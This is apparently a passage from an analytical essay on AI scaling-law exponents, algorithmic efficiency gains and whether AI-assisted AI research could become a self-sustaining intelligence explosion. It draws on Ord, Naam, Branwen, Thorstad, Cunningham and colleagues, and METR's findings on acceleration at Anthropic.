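| 4 × 10^21 | 2.20 | 0.38 | 12 |
| 3 × 10^23 | 1.99 | 0.18 | 26 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 1.90 | 0.084 | 55 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1.86 | 0.047 | 98 |

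Between the first row and the third, total loss falls by 14%, while the loss above the floor falls by 78%. People who have used both GPT-2 and GPT-4 would probably find that 78% better matches the improvement they noticed.

But Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03 nats, and in the last row a model at the yardstick is only 0.047 nats above the floor. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula described Hoffmann and colleagues' models well, but that its predictions for larger models got worse as the gap in computation grew. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating such laws as local empirical models rather than universal theorems, and a power of 5.6 deserves the same caution.

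### Better algorithms: the constant or the exponent?

According to figures Ord took from Epoch AI, the computation used in training grew about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. He thought the algorithms were changing only the constant k. He wrote that repeatedly lowering the constant does not turn an algorithm with a terrible growth rate into a good one.

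That is true of a single reduction, but these reductions repeat. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023 (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget could halve the loss above the floor in about four years, but would need 14 years to halve the total loss under the 2020 law. Lu argues that continued scaling depends on repeated doublings of efficiency in hardware, engineering and algorithms, because the scaling law determines only how much computation a result takes, not what that computation costs.

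Other estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier model's capabilities with less computation. The reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold a year, but the paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

The evidence on Ord's claim about the constant is mixed. In support, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) tested formulas in which α and β could improve over the years, and found negligible improvement. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments instead of fitting formulas to old results. They took a modern Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and removed the main improvements made since 2017. The model needed more computation, but the exponent hardly changed. Together, all the improvements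 they tested reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than ten.

The exponent did change when Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale because its exponent is lower. They extrapolate that the switch from LSTMs to Transformers had reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 350 by 2023, out of a total factor of 3,360 that they could account for. This is a long extrapolation, since their models had at most 29 million parameters.

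If they are right, Ord is mostly correct about the years since 2017 but wrong about the most important advance before then. Their result also changes what "efficiency gains per year" means. If nobody invented anything after the Transformer but developers quadrupled their computation each year, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would still grow every year, because it is larger at larger scales. A researcher would report steady algorithmic progress when using the LSTM as the reference, but none when using the Transformer.

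### Replies to Ord

In February 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum published Ord's series of essays on scaling, and readers questioned him in Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. The most substantial objection came from Ben West, who pointed to a post by OpenAI with graphs in which the company's computation and revenue both roughly tripled each year. He suggested that if the value of the models grows as fast as their cost, the economics may be fine whatever happens to the loss.

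Ord replied that this would require revenue to rise as almost exactly the first power of computation, whereas the power for the loss is 0.05. He found such a neat relation hard to believe, given how many other things affect revenue, and thought it more likely that growing revenue was paying for the computation. Nick Laing, another reader, pointed out that two years of data on two rising quantities show very little about cause and effect. Both are reasonable objections to OpenAI's graphs, but they don't show that value grows slowly. When West asked for evidence on how value depends on capability, nobody in the thread offered any.

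Ord also clarified that he was neutral on whether the scaling laws would continue to hold. He claimed that adding more computation would soon contribute about half as much to progress as it had since 2020. Companies had already moved from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, to two newer ways of using computation: reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and letting the model work for longer on each question. Ord thought these would run out too, unless someone found another method to replace them. He expected a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

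Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, had already raised a difficulty. He said that people who thought pre-training was hitting a wall were very likely right, but that pessimists about AI progress had probably been wrong on balance, because companies found other things to scale. The exponent for test loss applies to only one method, and developers can switch to others.

### Measures with a meaningful scale

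Ord discusses OpenAI's graph for its o1 model, in which the percentage of correct answers on a mathematics exam rises by the same amount each time computation is multiplied by a given factor. Ord concludes that the computation needed grows exponentially with the score, which is correct when the score is a percentage. But the number of points a model gains depends on how many questions of each difficulty the examiners happened to choose.

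*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring the length of task that a model can complete. A model that makes errors at a constant rate, like the imaginary Tower of Hanoi player, has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, where p is its accuracy per step. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. This improvement in accuracy would raise an exam score by less than one percentage point, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

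They tested this with a deliberately easy task. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named the words one at a time while the model kept a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but larger ones stayed accurate for more steps, and the benefit of size didn't seem to diminish. They decided not to fit a scaling law because each family of models had at most four sizes. The formula was also too simple, since models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in their input. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this.

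Task length has a unit that doesn't depend on computation or on a choice of exam questions, particularly if we measure it by the time a skilled person would take. A two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task, and hiring someone to do it usually costs about twice as much. It is less clear that a model that can do it is twice as valuable. West thought that too simple, and a model that can finish a whole project may well be worth more than one that can only finish its two halves separately.

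METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes such a measure for software tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that half the time GPT-4 (March 2023) could complete tasks of about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) could complete tasks of 214 minutes. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and said that its own tasks were too short to measure anything longer.

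Sinha and colleagues cite a doubling time of seven months for this measure. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires success 80% of the time. Comparing these doubling times with Ord's figures gives a rough exponent. If computation grows fourfold a year, it rises as the 1.2th power of task length with the seven-month doubling time and as the 0.7th power with the 4.2-month one. Including the threefold gain from algorithms raises these exponents to about 2.1 and 1.3.

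These exponents are far below 20, or even 5.6, but they are much weaker evidence. Ord's objection to OpenAI's graphs applies to them too, since they come from dividing the growth rates of two quantities that rose over the same years. During those years, companies also hired more researchers and used more computation each time a model ran. Ord mentioned in the thread that this extra computation per run could keep METR's measure rising, because the measure takes little account of cost. Measuring the exponent properly would require training models in the same way with different amounts of computation, as Kaplan and colleagues did for the loss.

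Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Like a chess rating, the index is useful for comparing gains but has no natural unit, so an exponent relating training cost to the score would mean little.

The index is a reasonable check on whether progress has slowed, because that only requires comparing one year's gain with another's. In Epoch AI's figures of September 2026, the gain since September 2024 is about 14 points a year, and the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is about 16. There is no sign of a slowdown so far, despite the high exponent for the loss. Ord's forecast was mainly about 2027 and later, so these figures don't refute it.

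## Designing better AI with AI: why it matters whether the exponent exceeds one

Human researchers have so far made most of the algorithmic improvements that make language models cheaper to train, but AI systems now do part of that research. If each system speeds up the search for the next, progress might keep getting faster, a process the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion in 1965. Whether this happens depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find as AI gets better at finding them.

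### Naam's square law

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam addressed this question in 2014 in two guest posts on the novelist Charles Stross's blog. He wrote that even the fastest and least accurate methods of modelling molecules take time proportional to N², and supposed that designing a mind of intelligence N might also take time proportional to N². In a passage that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, he concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI "only 70% as intelligent as itself".

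An AI at level 2 supplies two units of effort, and building a mind at level N takes N² units, so the AI can build a mind at level √2, or about 1.41. That mind can build one at level 1.19, which can build one at level 1.09, and the levels keep falling towards 1, where the human team started.

But under this rule the team couldn't have built the first AI in the same time. Level 2 takes four units of effort, so the team, which supplies one unit a year, needs four years. If the AI also works for four years, it supplies eight units and builds an AI at level √8, or about 2.83, which is 41% above its own level.

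Naam's second post avoids this problem. It includes a chart by a reader, Paul Baumbart, in which intelligence means the ability to do AI research and a mind at level 1 can create one at level 2. Naam reported that improvement levelled off under almost any non-linear difficulty. If creating a mind at level N takes N^k units of work, with k > 1, and every generation gets the same working time, intelligence levels off at 2^(k/(k−1)).

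| Exponent (k) | First AI | Second AI | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 3.8 | 2,048 |

All four rows level off, but an AI that does research two thousand times as well as its builders would still change the world.

Naam's argument assumes that intelligence can be measured on a scale where one mind can be twice as intelligent as another, that no generation of AI gets more hardware or time than the last, and that every AI designs its successor from scratch, without using its own design. The last assumption is the least plausible, because an AI could copy its own software and have a successor 100% as intelligent as itself with almost no effort.

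### Two replies

The science fiction writer William Hertling agreed with Naam that an AI wouldn't leap far beyond people within days or weeks. His main additional reason was the time needed to test improvements. Suppose the first human-level AI needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas to test, each of which takes 10 hours of training and two hours of checks. If it can test only one at a time, a single round of improvements takes 1.4 years.

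Hertling expected a slower takeoff through copying and cheaper hardware. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that needs 10,000 computers will need only 100 ten years later and one after twenty. People would then live alongside many such AIs, even if none was cleverer than the first.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen treats Naam's posts as one case of a broader argument that complexity theory will keep AI weak. He reconstructs the argument in eight steps, of which the first five are premises:

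1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are in difficult complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

The last three steps lead to the conclusion that AIs, individually and together, will have only small long-term consequences. Branwen accepts the logic but thinks every premise is questionable or false. The first two treat worst cases as typical, and the third leaves out constant factors and the option of buying more computers.

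He argues against the fourth and fifth that small advantages often decide competitions and then add up. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of about 3,358, while Magnus Carlsen's peak was 2,882. With that gap, the program's expected score is 94% per game. If no game is drawn, it wins a five-game match 99.8% of the time.

Branwen also compares animals by their number of neurons. A mouse has 71 million, a cat has about 11 times as many, and a person has about 113 times as many as a cat. He doubts that a cat is anything like 11 times as clever as a mouse. Brains therefore already seem to have diminishing returns, but this hasn't stopped people from transforming the planet.

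These objections refute the claim that complexity theory shows AI will be weak, but they don't show that AI will improve itself quickly. Branwen suggests adding more hardware, but under Naam's law each doubling of intelligence takes four times as much computation.

### Letting the work accumulate

In a better model, each AI starts from the work of earlier ones. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research it can do per year on a fixed set of computers. If programmers make the software twice as efficient, twice as many copies can run, so A doubles. Let the total effort needed to reach level A, counting from the beginning, be A^β, where β is the difficulty exponent.

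Raising the level from A to A + dA takes βA^(β−1) · dA units of effort. The AI supplies A units a year, so

βA^(β−1) · dA/dt = A.

Dividing both sides by βA^β gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = A^(1−β)/β.

As the software improves, its growth rate rises if β is below one and falls if β is above one. If β is exactly one, the growth rate stays constant and the level grows exponentially. Naam's square law is the case β = 2, for which dA/dt is 1/2, so the level rises by the same amount every year without limit. Even if the total effort grew exponentially with A, the level would keep rising, though only about as fast as the logarithm of time.

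Each doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes one year.

| β | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 0.8 | 10 months | 7 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 14 months | 21 months | 20 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 16 years | 1,023 years |
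| 3 | 4 years | 256 years | 350,000 years |

When β is 0.5, the formula predicts an infinite level after 3.4 years. That can't happen, so β must rise at some point. The LessWrong forum post *the ai explosion might never happen* quotes an account in which the accelerating case is a "software singularity" and the slowing case is a "software fizzle". In that account, the first is expected to turn into the second once the returns get worse.

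Whether β exceeds one matters a great deal in the long run, but less over a limited range. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take about six years if β is 0.8 and twenty if it is 1.2, and society would have trouble keeping up with either pace. The difference between 1.2 and 2 matters far more over such a range, although both values exceed one.

This exponent also has the advantage over others in such arguments that rescaling doesn't change it. Suppose we measure intelligence on another scale, s, where a mind supplies s^a units of effort a year and reaching level s takes s^b in total. Then β = b/a. Replacing s with its square halves both a and b, so β stays the same. Naam assumed that b was 2 and, without giving a reason, that a was 1. If a mind twice as intelligent could do eight times as much research, a would be 3, β would be 2/3 and his square law would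 lead to acceleration.

### Measuring the return to research

Economists usually work with the return to research, r = 1/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Growth accelerates if r is above one.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a slightly more general law from the economist Charles Jones:

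dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β).

Here L is the amount of research labour, and λ is below one if researchers get in one another's way. The return to research is λ/β. During steady growth, this ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort, so we can estimate it without knowing λ and β separately.

Cunningham and colleagues take both software efficiency and research effort to have roughly tripled each year, which puts r at about one, the threshold. But the estimates of efficiency growth they cite vary widely. The table shows the r for each estimate, calculated as the logarithm of the estimate divided by the logarithm of three.

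| Estimate of software progress | Efficiency gain per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pre-training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pre-training, estimate from 2024 | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All methods, estimate from 2025 | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All methods, estimate from 2026 | 10 times | 2.1 |

The number of staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year. If research effort only doubled each year, every value of r would be about 1.6 times higher. The 8.4-month halving time from the previous section gives an r of about 0.9, but even if we knew the growth in research effort exactly, the confidence interval for the halving time would allow an r anywhere from 0.5 to 1.7.

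Other estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found an r of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden chose a central value of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2024 study and a 2025 study by Daniel Eth and Davidson for the finding that software progress would slow if research effort stayed constant. Progress would slow for any positive β, so this finding doesn't show which side of the threshold β is on.

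### Thorstad and the chip researchers

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that diminishing returns make an intelligence explosion unlikely. He draws partly on work by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s (The Korea Times, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, 2026).

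The growth in chip research effort is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't show that β is above one. Over about four decades, research effort grew 18-fold, or roughly four doublings, while chip density doubled about every two years, or some 20 times in all. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of density, so the return to research was about five and β about 0.2. If denser chips had supplied research effort in proportion to their density, progress would have accelerated sharply. But people did most of the research, so keeping the pace steady took ever more of them.

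Thorstad has another argument that this calculation doesn't address. He points out that enormous increases in computing power have produced only roughly linear improvement in tasks such as chess. But rating points aren't a natural unit of skill, as we saw earlier, and we can't use them to work out how much more research an AI does when its performance improves.

His call for strong evidence is better justified, because an explosion needs β to stay below one over many doublings. A return of five for chips doesn't imply a similar return for AI software, and the estimates for AI cover only a few years.

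### Experiments need hardware

The model assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, but they also need computers for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs, and most of the rest into experiments.

Suppose research effort is A^α · H^(1−α), where H is a fixed amount of hardware and α is the importance of thinking relative to hardware. The growth rate then varies as A^(α−β), so growth accelerates only if β is below α. Economists often estimate α from the share of spending that goes to thinking, assuming that companies divide their budgets sensibly. Researchers' salaries have made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If α is one third, growth accelerates only if r exceeds three, well above most of the estimates in the table.

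The bottleneck may be less severe, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If every doubling of A allowed twice as many useful experiments on the same computers, H would effectively rise with A and the threshold would return to one. This depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. The benefit would be smaller if the best ideas improve only large models, as the Transformer's advantage over older networks suggests.

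Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability and T is training computation. Better algorithms raise A, which increases capability until A reaches T. Capability then stays at T² until someone buys more computers. It is not yet known how well thinking can replace hardware. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's coauthors, tried to measure this from changes in relative prices, but their results were inconclusive.

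AI may also speed up only part of the work. If training consists of two equally expensive processes, and AI makes one almost free but doesn't change the other, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts in which progress speeds up for a while and then depends on the part that AI can't yet improve.

### How strong was the loop in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues also tested the threshold with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. In their model, one more point on the index requires about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. If r equals one, that gain requires about 15% more research effort. Improvement therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

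One estimate of how close companies were to a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. About a year later, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up from a related model, Claude Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, so the loop has about 56% of the strength it needs to sustain itself.

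They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times, and an earlier METR study found that AI tools made engineers less productive. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's staff survey was too small and too coarse, and that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

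The next table shows how the strength of the loop depends on both uncertain numbers. If the strength is one or more, progress would accelerate without more staff or hardware.

| Speed-up over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength if r = 1 | Loop strength if r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.2 |

The conclusion that AI had not reached the threshold therefore depends on the choice of r. Combining the highest estimate of software progress with the staff's own figure would put the loop above the threshold. Two of the authors acknowledged in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

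In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2, close to the top row of the table. He no longer argues that an AI could build only something worse than itself, and he expects very rapid progress without a runaway.

Naam's best evidence is OpenAI's record of its models' work on real research tasks. The models finished 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes without human help. Their success rate was 80% for tasks of about 15 minutes, and the task length for that rate was no greater in July than for January through July as a whole. On METR's benchmark of coding tasks, Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate at about three hours. The two sets of tasks differ, as Naam says, but the gap is a good reason not to treat benchmark results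 as a measure of research ability.

The companies' other figures are more impressive but harder to interpret. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of Claude Code, and code output per person has risen eightfold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures show that both companies find AI useful, but an eightfold increase in code doesn't imply an eightfold increase in research. Naam also notes that Anthropic's graph shows no research tasks that AI completed autonomously.

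### The doubling at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

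This is the strongest evidence yet that AI speeds up AI research, but a doubled pace doesn't mean that the loop sustains itself. Suppose growth in staff and hardware would by itself produce progress at speed v, and the loop has strength s. The progress v speeds up research enough to add a further sv, which adds s²v, and so on. If r is one and s is below one, the total is

v + sv + s²v + … = v/(1 − s).

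A loop of strength 0.5 therefore doubles the pace, but progress would still slow if staff and hardware stopped growing. A 1.9-fold increase in pace corresponds to a strength of 0.47, and its confidence interval corresponds to strengths from 0.33 to 0.64. A strength of 0.1 to 0.2, as Naam estimates, would raise the pace by only 11% to 25%, so if METR is right, his estimate looks too low for Anthropic.

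These conversions are rough because the formula gives the pace that progress settles at when s stays constant, and a year may be too short for it to settle. The loop is stronger than 0.47 if the pace is still rising towards its final value, and weaker if AI gave researchers a one-off boost that will fade as easy improvements run out.

Outsiders also can't easily check the result. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index and include models it hasn't released. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating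 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much."

Staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research effort really had doubled, r is one, and the newer model was less than 4.5 index points better, the loop would have passed the threshold. But the figures came from informal polls, and METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey in the spring.

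Even if the loop never passes the threshold, the constant factor could make progress fast. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, expects an automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work each week as a person, because it works faster and never stops. If hardware allowed research to speed up by that much, every duration in the table of doublings would be one-fiftieth as long. The first ten doublings would take about five months instead of 20 years with β = 1.2, and about 20 years instead of a thousand with Naam's square law.
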